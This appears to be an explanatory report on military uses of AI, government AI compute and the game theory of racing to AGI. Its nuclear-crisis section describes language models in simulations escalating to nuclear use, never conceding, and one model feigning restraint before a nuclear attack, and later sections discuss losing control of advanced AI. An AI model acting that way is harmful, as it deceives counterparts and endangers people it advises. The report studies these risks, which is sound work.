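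The second use of AI made the error harder to notice. Officers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and apparently nothing in this one showed that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with these systems told CNN the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before.

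The story is specific and plausible, but nobody has confirmed it independently. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. If the account is accurate, it also gives some evidence that human review can work, since officials stopped the boarding after examining a single report closely. Reviewing a thousand targets in a day that closely is much harder.

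### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers use simulations to study how language models handle nuclear crises, because no government would let a model manage a real one as an experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, with 329 turns in total, in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of the three models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

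On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and chose an action at the same time. Each publicly announced what it intended to do, but could privately choose a different action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given only descriptions of the actions, without numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent an accident, and notified only the model whose choice it had replaced.

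At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides in all, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident rule, which turned already extreme choices into all-out war.

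In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

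In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent. In one of these, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2's actions tended to fall short of its threats, and had predicted a conventional attack. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

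An earlier study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, also found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have conceded more often in the same game. But different models have now tended to escalate in different kinds of test, so the tendency is less likely to result from the design of a single test.

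It is less certain that role-play predicts the advice a model would give a real government. A model playing a president in a game with a winner has reason to pursue victory, and nobody dies if it chooses badly. Its training data also include thrillers and accounts of war games, in which crises tend to get worse. An official who asks the same model for options in a real crisis gives it a different task, and can reject what it suggests. Researchers could test this more directly by asking models for advice on the same crisis, with the request worded in several ways, and having experts judge the answers without knowing which came from a machine.

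Payne's result applies directly to one military use of AI, because that use is itself role-play. A staff may have AI play the enemy to test its own plans. If the simulated enemy never backs down, a blockade or an ultimatum will fail in every run, and the staff may conclude that only force can work. More runs would not correct the error. Before relying on such a simulation, a staff would need to check that the simulated enemy gives way about as often as real governments have in similar crises.

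### How little of this tests strategy

Thunderforge comes closer to strategic planning than any of these systems. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI won a prototype contract to combine its AI agents with Microsoft's language models and with Lattice, a software platform from the weapons maker Anduril. The first users are the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to Defense One (2025), the system should help them develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments, partly by running simulations and war games between AI agents.

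The Indo-Pacific command arranged to try Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* quotes a command official as saying this was the command's first use of such online AI tools. Such an exercise could show whether a staff plans a campaign better with AI, but neither the command nor the companies appear to have published any results.

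A good test of strategic planning by AI would compare it with human planners and set its plans against an opponent who adapts. None of the military evidence clearly meets both conditions.

| Evidence | Kind of evidence | Level of decision | Compared with human planners? | Faced an opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 3 | Air Force trial | Tactical | Yes | No, graders judged the plans |
| Maven in Iran | Official claims and press reports | Tactical | No | Yes, in war |
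| Payne's crises | Simulation | Strategic | No | Yes, another model |
| Thunderforge | Official announcements | Operational and strategic | No published result | Yes, in an exercise |

Claims about AI in war are biased in both directions. Officials usually announce successes, and they count what is easy to count, such as targets and minutes. Journalists more often hear from insiders when something has gone wrong. Two known errors are therefore weak evidence of how often AI misleads a headquarters, since nobody outside knows how many AI-assisted reports were right or how many errors went unnoticed.

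Outside the armed forces, the best evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players control rival European powers and make and break alliances. Payne cites a 2021 study in which AI reached superhuman performance in versions of the game without negotiation. This shows that machines can beat human opponents who adapt over a long contest. But a program can practise the game thousands of times under fixed rules, which is impossible with a real campaign.

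Headquarters exercises are more realistic, but they are too rare to measure modest improvements. Suppose AI raised a staff's chance of winning an exercise from 50 to 70 per cent. In ten exercises with AI and ten without, the staff would be expected to win seven with AI and five without, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

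## How much AI compute can governments call on?

Governments own a small share of the world's AI compute, and companies own most of the rest. A government that wants more can build data centres, rent capacity, or arrange to be served before other customers in an emergency. The United States has most of the world's AI compute on its soil, but its plan for a large government-owned supply depended on money that Congress had not approved by early December 2026. China has fewer and less efficient chips, but Chinese law gives the state stronger claims on privately owned chips.

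### Who has the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, gives one of the most detailed public estimates of each country's share of AI compute. They collected public information on about 500 AI clusters and added up peak performance by country and by type of owner. In March 2025, about 75 per cent of the performance they counted was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the total, up from 40 per cent in 2019.

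The researchers found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may disclose less than American ones. If the researchers found 20 per cent of American capacity, 10 per cent of Chinese capacity and 15 per cent of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 63 per cent for the United States and 25 per cent for China.

Official Chinese figures suggest a smaller share. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops in mid-2025 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). That equals roughly 800,000 H100s, or about 5 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide by January 2026. The comparison somewhat understates China's share, because the world total grew between the two counts. China's share could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 25 per cent, but the United States has far more at either end of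 that range.

A government can't necessarily use the chips on its territory. The American government's most powerful machine for nuclear weapons work, El Capitan at Livermore, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI tasks. That is about 3 per cent of the 1,475,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI now lists for the company-owned data centre Colossus 2.

### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's plan to close this gap is called the AI Arsenal. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a request for $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October 2026. The money would buy government-owned AI supercomputers and build several hardened data centres for them at the same time. The buildings would be accredited as SCIFs, the American standard for facilities that handle the most sensitive intelligence. Having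 these buildings ready would remove one of the main delays in moving secret work onto a large cluster.

Other reports put the request at $46 billion or $4.2 billion. The three figures are compatible, but these two are both labeled "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists a request for $46.0 billion under that name. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers a single line in the Pentagon's procurement budget, which excludes research and running costs.

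Of the $39.4 billion the overview requests for defence-wide procurement, about $4.7 billion is for missiles and $1.0 billion is for an investment fund. The remaining $33.7 billion equals the sum of the AI Arsenal and the $4.2 billion line. A similar subtraction indicates that the last $12.3 billion is in operation and maintenance, the account that normally pays for services and upkeep.

| Part of the $46.0 billion | Billion dollars | Account |
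|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | 29.5 | Procurement |
| Line named "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" | 4.2 | Procurement |
| Remainder | 12.3 | Operation and maintenance |

This breakdown is an inference from the totals, but it would be a strange coincidence if the sums matched for any other reason.

The Pentagon justifies the money by arguing that it now buys AI chips in small, disconnected clusters as each office needs them, which wastes chips and bargaining power. It wants a central core for training models, regional centres beside the major military commands in the United States and abroad, and computers in shipping containers for units in the field. Despite the word "sovereign", the Pentagon also plans to invest in some facilities that contractors would own and operate, and it would still depend on a company for those.

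According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion as of August and had 946 MW of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. The site has grown since. At that price, the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion would buy about 780 MW, and the full $46 billion about 1.2 gigawatts. With the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, 780 MW would provide about 920,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twenty times the AI capacity of El Capitan.

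The real figure would probably be lower, since hardened buildings on several sites cost more than one commercial site. If this raised the price per gigawatt by half, the $29.5 billion would buy about 520 MW. Chip prices may also change before the Pentagon can place its orders. Even on the higher estimate, the Pentagon would have less power than the largest private site already has.

The companies also spend on this scale every year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the companies' first-quarter results. The AI Arsenal request is about 4 per cent of that. Some of the $725 billion goes on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services, so the request is a larger share of their spending on AI alone. However, the companies can replace ageing chips from each year's revenue, while the Pentagon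 requested a single payment.

### What happened to the money

All $46 billion was in the riskier part of the budget request, the $350 billion that the administration sought through reconciliation, a procedure for certain tax and spending bills. It requested another $1.1 trillion through the ordinary process. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* explains that a reconciliation bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while ordinary bills normally need 60 votes. Republicans could therefore have passed the reconciliation bill without Democratic votes, as they did in July 2025 with one that included about $157 billion for defence.

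Some Republicans also disliked the plan. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argued that one-time money cannot support programmes that need steady funding. It added that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee was thinking mainly of missiles, but its argument applies at least as well to AI chips, which fall behind within a few years, so a one-time purchase would give the Pentagon only one generation of them.

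On 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January. They have signalled that they would block the increase, according to *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. Adam Smith, who is due to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants a defence budget of no more than $1 trillion. The outgoing Republican majority could still pass a reconciliation bill before January, but *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) judged three days after the election that this was probably no longer possible. By early December the bill appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, though President Trump still insisted on the full amount.

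Congress could instead put some of the money into the ordinary defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, released on 16 November, moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion request there. *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the draft by the committee's Republicans, lists $40.6 billion for long-term missile contracts and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield. The administration had wanted to fund both through reconciliation, so at most about $19 billion is left for everything else the committee moved, including drones and aircraft. The draft therefore can't include the whole AI Arsenal, and may include little or none of it.

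Neither of the year's two main defence bills was final in early December. The policy bill sets rules and authorises programmes, while the spending bill provides the money. One analyst gave the policy bill about even odds. A stopgap law was keeping the government running until 11 December. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported that some Democrats liked the option of passing another short stopgap and leaving the decisions to the new Congress.

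Delay is especially bad for a new programme because stopgap laws mostly continue the previous year's funding, and the $4.2 billion line received nothing in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon could still pay for some chips by taking money from other projects. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that without reconciliation the department "just won’t be able to buy as much or move as fast". He was speaking of weapons in general. Computing clusters would have to compete for the same money as missiles, after a war that depleted missile stocks.

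Chips are also useless to a military staff without software that fits its work. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) complained that a separate request to Congress in June, largely for the costs of the Iran war, included no money for AI software. His firm sells planning software, so he has an interest in such funding, but in 1993 Congress's auditors made a similar complaint about DARPA's hardware purchases.

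### Renting, leasing and priority access

Even without the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon can rent computing from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have competed for its cloud orders since 2022 under a contract worth up to $9 billion. In November 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for American government customers, including regions cleared for secret and top-secret work. That is more computing capacity than the $46 billion request would buy, at nearly the same price per gigawatt. If Amazon builds it all, the government could have a very large cleared supply without paying for construction, but Amazon would own the machines and many agencies would share them.

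Armed services can also offer companies land. American law lets the Army lease out land it does not currently need, for at least the market rent, and the Army has invited developers to build data centres on its bases. Developers get a large, guarded site and sometimes get electricity sooner. The Army can take rent in services as well as cash, so it might bargain for a share of the computing. Unless the lease includes such a term, the Army controls access to the site and can refuse to renew the lease, but has no right to use the chips.

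The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, including those for nuclear weapons, has arranged to share some of its new computers with companies. In November 2025, President Trump ordered it to begin the Genesis Mission, which is meant to join the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. The largest of the new machines the department had already announced, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. An official told Reuters that the department would host two others at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, companies would supply the hardware and capital, and both would share the computing power.

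Sharing a machine with a company gets the government access sooner and for less money. But a military staff that needed the whole machine in a crisis would have to interrupt the company's work, which it could do only if the contract allowed it. Genesis is also mainly a science programme. It could help with weapons research, where a large cluster may be most valuable to the military, but a command that wanted to compare war plans would need a separate arrangement.

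The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in emergencies. In a major war, the companies would run military work before other customers' work. This could provide a lot of compute at little cost in peacetime. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents in total. A right to a tenth of that would give the Pentagon about 490,000, more than half of what the AI Arsenal might buy.

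Such a right would be much less useful if the Pentagon had not already prepared each site for secret work and adapted its software to each company's chips. A company would also have to decide in advance which customers to cut off, and these might include hospitals, banks or arms makers. Staff could test these preparations in a yearly drill, as armies test the mobilisation of reservists. A priority agreement for chips might not cover models, so the Pentagon could get half a data centre without the right to run the frontier model that normally uses it. Whether the government could compel a company under the Defense Production Act is a separate legal question.

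American officials also have an interest in keeping private clusters running. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the gas turbines in Mississippi that power SpaceXAI's data centres, and the Justice Department has argued that national security is at stake. If a court accepts that argument, the ruling could protect the site's electricity supply, but it would not give the government any right to use the computing. The company could offer a priority agreement in return, but nothing in the case obliges it to do so.

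### China

China's government started by planning where data centres should go. Under its "East Data, West Computing" programme, approved in 2022, companies and local governments build data centres in eight regional hubs. Several hubs are in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, while most users are in the crowded east. The government also wants to link public and private data centres in a national network, so that a customer in one province can buy spare capacity in another.

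If the network worked well, it would give the state a single system for finding idle chips and sending work to them, which the United States lacks. In practice, much of the capacity is hard to use. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese data centres were running at about 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, after local governments had encouraged too much building. Many sites are small, far from their users, and equipped with chips from different makers, which need different software. Hundreds of such sites can process separate queries or run separate war simulations, but they can't easily train one large model together.

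Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, which American export controls restrict, but Beijing has pushed them to use domestic ones. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system had about 1.7 times the computing performance of Nvidia's 72-chip system but drew about four times the power, so each operation took more than twice as much electricity.

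A Huawei cluster that matched 780 megawatts of those Nvidia systems would need about 1.8 gigawatts. China could probably supply that, since it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. It is limited more by how many good chips and fast memory modules its factories can make. That limit may matter less to an army that mainly wants to run finished models than to a company that wants to train the best one.

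The People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys AI from many suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 of the PLA's AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were prominent among the winners, but universities and young private firms also won many contracts. Outsiders cannot add up the PLA's own compute from public notices, because these omit the most secret purchases and seldom state how much computing a system uses. China also publishes no equivalent of the $46 billion line.

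Reuters found in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the army can run the models on its own chips without asking the company or sending it any data. Reuters also cited a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Like the American speed claims, this one comes from the developers and is little evidence of the quality of the assessments. At more than 200 scenarios a second, the system is unlikely to have examined each one in depth.

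Chinese law also gives the state strong claims on private clusters. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the authorities requisition civilian property when the state mobilises for war, with compensation afterwards. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work even in peacetime. The Communist Party has committees inside large technology companies, and a company that resisted an order could expect little help from the courts. Beijing would therefore have less need than Washington to negotiate a priority agreement first.

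Those powers do not remove the practical obstacles. A Chinese officer with a requisition order would need the same preparations as an American one. Taking over the largest private clusters would also interrupt the companies that develop China's best models, which the army may want next year. Some of the compute is beyond the Chinese government's reach because Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. In a crisis, the host government could cut off their access, as could the American government through its licences.

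### Other states

Most other governments can call on far less. The European Union plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which it would finance jointly with companies from a €20 billion fund. They are meant for research and industry, and the EU has no army of its own that could use them. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the government has promised to increase public research computing twentyfold by 2030.

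The Gulf states have the money and energy to build on a larger scale. The United Arab Emirates is developing a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about four times the 1,246 MW of IT power that Epoch AI now lists for Colossus 2. Its developer, G42, has close ties to the ruling family, so the Emirati government has more influence over G42 than the US government has over Amazon. But the site depends on American chips and partners, including OpenAI and Oracle. If relations between the two governments broke down, the US government could hold back new chips, and the companies could withdraw their models and engineers. The Emirates would still have the buildings, power stations and any chips already delivered.

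## Would racing for the largest system make a state safer?

A government that compares its computing power with a rival's may conclude that it needs more. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and called for a race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for this purpose (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*). AGI is AI that does every kind of mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

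*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a racing state as one whose AI policy mainly aims to get AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids safety rules that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its rivals. A government that bought clusters mainly to run finished models would not be racing in this sense.

The case for racing has four premises. The first is that advanced AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The second is that a rival is racing for that advantage or soon will be. The third is that the rival's victory would be very bad, and the fourth is that racing raises a state's own chance of winning at a risk it can accept.

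Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024. He wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. He answered people who worried about safety by arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Other supporters of racing add that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

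### Would a lead be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would give a state a decisive advantage only under two conditions. It would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it became decisive. It would also have to undermine a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate.

The nuclear condition is very hard to meet. If a rival has 300 nuclear missiles and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, three survive on average, and the chance that none does is about 5 per cent. An attacker could improve these odds with missile defences, or with a cyberattack that disabled the whole command network at once. But its leaders would have to risk their cities on a method that nobody had tried in war. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear states could find countermeasures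 that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh think a superintelligence might have powers traditionally ascribed to gods, in which case nobody today can say what would stop it.

A sudden jump is easier to imagine because AI could speed up AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The leader would still have to turn that progress into weapons before the rival's research sped up too.

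Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether a small lead would be enough. They imagine numbered levels of AI capability and suggest that level 30 might dominate level 15 without dominating level 29. Keeping a 15-level gap would be hard, because a rival could steal the model's weights or train its own model on the leader's published outputs. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five can stop the best-resourced state hackers. A very fast leap also makes developers more likely to lose control of their system, in which case no state would have the advantage.

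A decisive advantage is possible, but it would take much more than owning the largest cluster. Leaders who fear a rival's advantage may act long before anyone knows whether it is real.

### Is China racing?

The public evidence suggests that China's leaders care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching superintelligence first. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and industries should use AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

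Governments' behaviour also suggests that they do not expect a model to decide the balance of power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many developers published their models' weights. A state that expected a model to be decisive would be unlikely to let its companies publish the weights. China's many small data centres are also better suited to wide use of AI than to one enormous training run.

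Some evidence, however, suggests that China is interested in superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's plan is not the government's, although Beijing has strong means of taking over a company's project. China is also short of advanced chips, which may partly explain its restraint. If its chip factories caught up, its leaders might abandon that restraint.

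Wide adoption of AI can also threaten a rival. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies such as electricity, expect military power to come from AI's gradual spread through the economy. If they are right, China could become a stronger opponent without racing to build the largest system. But the sensible American response would then be to adopt AI well at home, and reaching superintelligence first would matter much less.

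### How bad would it be to lose?

Supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage could dominate the world permanently. Few critics dispute how bad that would be, but Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory could also destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. A system that can defeat foreign armies could also be used to overpower opponents at home, and only a few people in a company or a security agency might control it. Because a race rewards secrecy, Congress and the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand.

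If this argument is right, the difference between winning and losing is smaller, but it doesn't disappear, because an American project would at least begin in a country with contested elections and independent courts.

A state also has to compare defeat with a catastrophe that ruins everyone, and people have disagreed sharply about which is worse. Those who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War considered defeat worse than nuclear war. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

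Katzke and Futerman show how a leader who considers losing control of an AI system as bad as subjection to a rival could persuade himself to race. Suppose he sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of his own system if he races, and a 20 per cent chance that the rival builds one if he holds back. The rival's system would end in either lost control or his country's subjection. Racing then looks half as dangerous to him as restraint, even though it puts everyone at risk.

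### What racing adds to the danger

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the premises of the case for racing and argues that the dangers follow from them. If AI really would give a decisive advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The rival might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and there would be little reason to race against it. The state could try to hide its project, but a very large cluster is hard to hide. The rival might also not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner's healthy lead is therefore most likely to provoke an attack when it is large enough to leave time for safety.

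The argument is weaker if rivals would not attack. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be an extreme response to something that looks harmless. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of such a war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers.

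War could also begin through misjudgement. Nobody can measure AI capability the way they can count missile silos in satellite images, and even estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary widely. Two governments could therefore each believe they would win a confrontation. Taiwan adds to the danger because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

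Rendall and colleagues call the combined danger a triple risk: the United States could lose the race, start a war, or help to bring about AI that no one controls. The last danger grows as AI development speeds up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

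They also respond to the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Much of that research consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further. Such tests are useful only if the developer can stop without falling too far behind, and a racing developer can't. Other protections, such as laws and agreements between hostile governments, don't come from laboratories, and faster chips won't bring them about sooner.

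These arguments give good reason to think that racing raises the risk of catastrophe. They don't establish how large the risk is, and a state's best choice depends heavily on that.

### A race between two states

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race or to be cautious. Each values its own victory at 1, the rival's victory at 1 − e, and a catastrophe at 0, so e measures how bad it is to lose to the rival. If only one state races, it wins. Otherwise, each is equally likely to win. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability d, while a cautious winner never does. The table shows one state's expected payoff when e is 0.6.

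| What the states do | Expected value | If d = 0.1 | If d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 1 − e/2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| This state races alone | 1 − d | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both race | (1 − d)(1 − e/2) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Only the rival races | (1 − d)(1 − e) | 0.36 | 0.24 |

When d is 0.1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.90 instead of 0.70 if the rival is cautious, and 0.63 instead of 0.36 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.63 each, although each would have got 0.70 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious means little here, because each state gains by breaking it.

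When d is 0.4, a state that races alone gets only 0.60. A state that trusts its rival to be cautious now does best by being cautious too, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state facing a racing rival gets 0.42 by racing and 0.24 by holding back. If it held back, the rival would win, and any catastrophe would still reach both countries. The game has changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a "stag hunt", a problem of trust in which both states prefer mutual caution but each will choose it only if it expects the other to do the same.

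The change happens when d reaches e/2, which is 0.30 in this example. A state that fears defeat more will accept more danger. If it thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as catastrophe, e is 1 and the state will race alone at any risk below 50 per cent.

Mutual caution can also fail because the states disagree about d. Suppose one government believes that d is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.1. The optimistic government races whatever the other does. The worried one expects this, and by its own estimate it then does better by racing too (0.42 against 0.24). Both race, although one believes there is a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even two worried governments can race if each thinks the other is optimistic. A worried government could share its evidence, but an optimistic one may suspect a trick to slow it down.

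### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, conclude that the real situation is a problem of trust, but their payoffs imply that states need very different amounts of it. The last column below shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too.

| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
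|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Illustration with d = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 64% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters and that the percentages are not estimates. But the spread shows that calling the race a trust problem settles little, since a government might easily be 11 per cent confident in its rival without being anywhere near 64 per cent.

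The paper reaches its final payoffs by adjusting a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. It lowers mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. With those changes, racing still never does worse than restraint. The game becomes a trust problem only when the paper raises mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which supporters of racing doubt. The paper didn't need to assume those benefits, because a state that races alone also risks a catastrophe, and in the illustration that risk is enough by itself to make the game a trust problem.

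### What the published models add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the earliest well-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choices, danger rises with the number of teams and their hostility to one another, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

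They found, surprisingly, that knowing where the teams stand also increases the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead, and a leader that knows this has reason to cut safety as well. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a cut would change anything. Spies who reveal exactly how close two programmes are could therefore make a race more dangerous, while inspectors who confirm that neither side is racing would help to prevent one.

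*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. Each of two states either races or pauses. A win by a state that raced carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a win by one that paused carries none. Unlike in the illustration, a state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes all, and more if the loser shares in the benefits. Catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be far greater than 1.

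Their formulas give the value of C at which pausing becomes the better choice. The table shows the results for two equally capable states. "Uncertainty" is their measure of doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. Racing improves a state's odds less when uncertainty is high.

| Stakes and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
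| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty (0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, a mutual pause is stable only if catastrophe is more than one and a half times as bad as victory is good. A government that feared extinction could easily think it is that bad. Catastrophe has to be much worse still before a state would pause while its rival races, as in the illustration. Between the two thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on how much the rivals trust each other.

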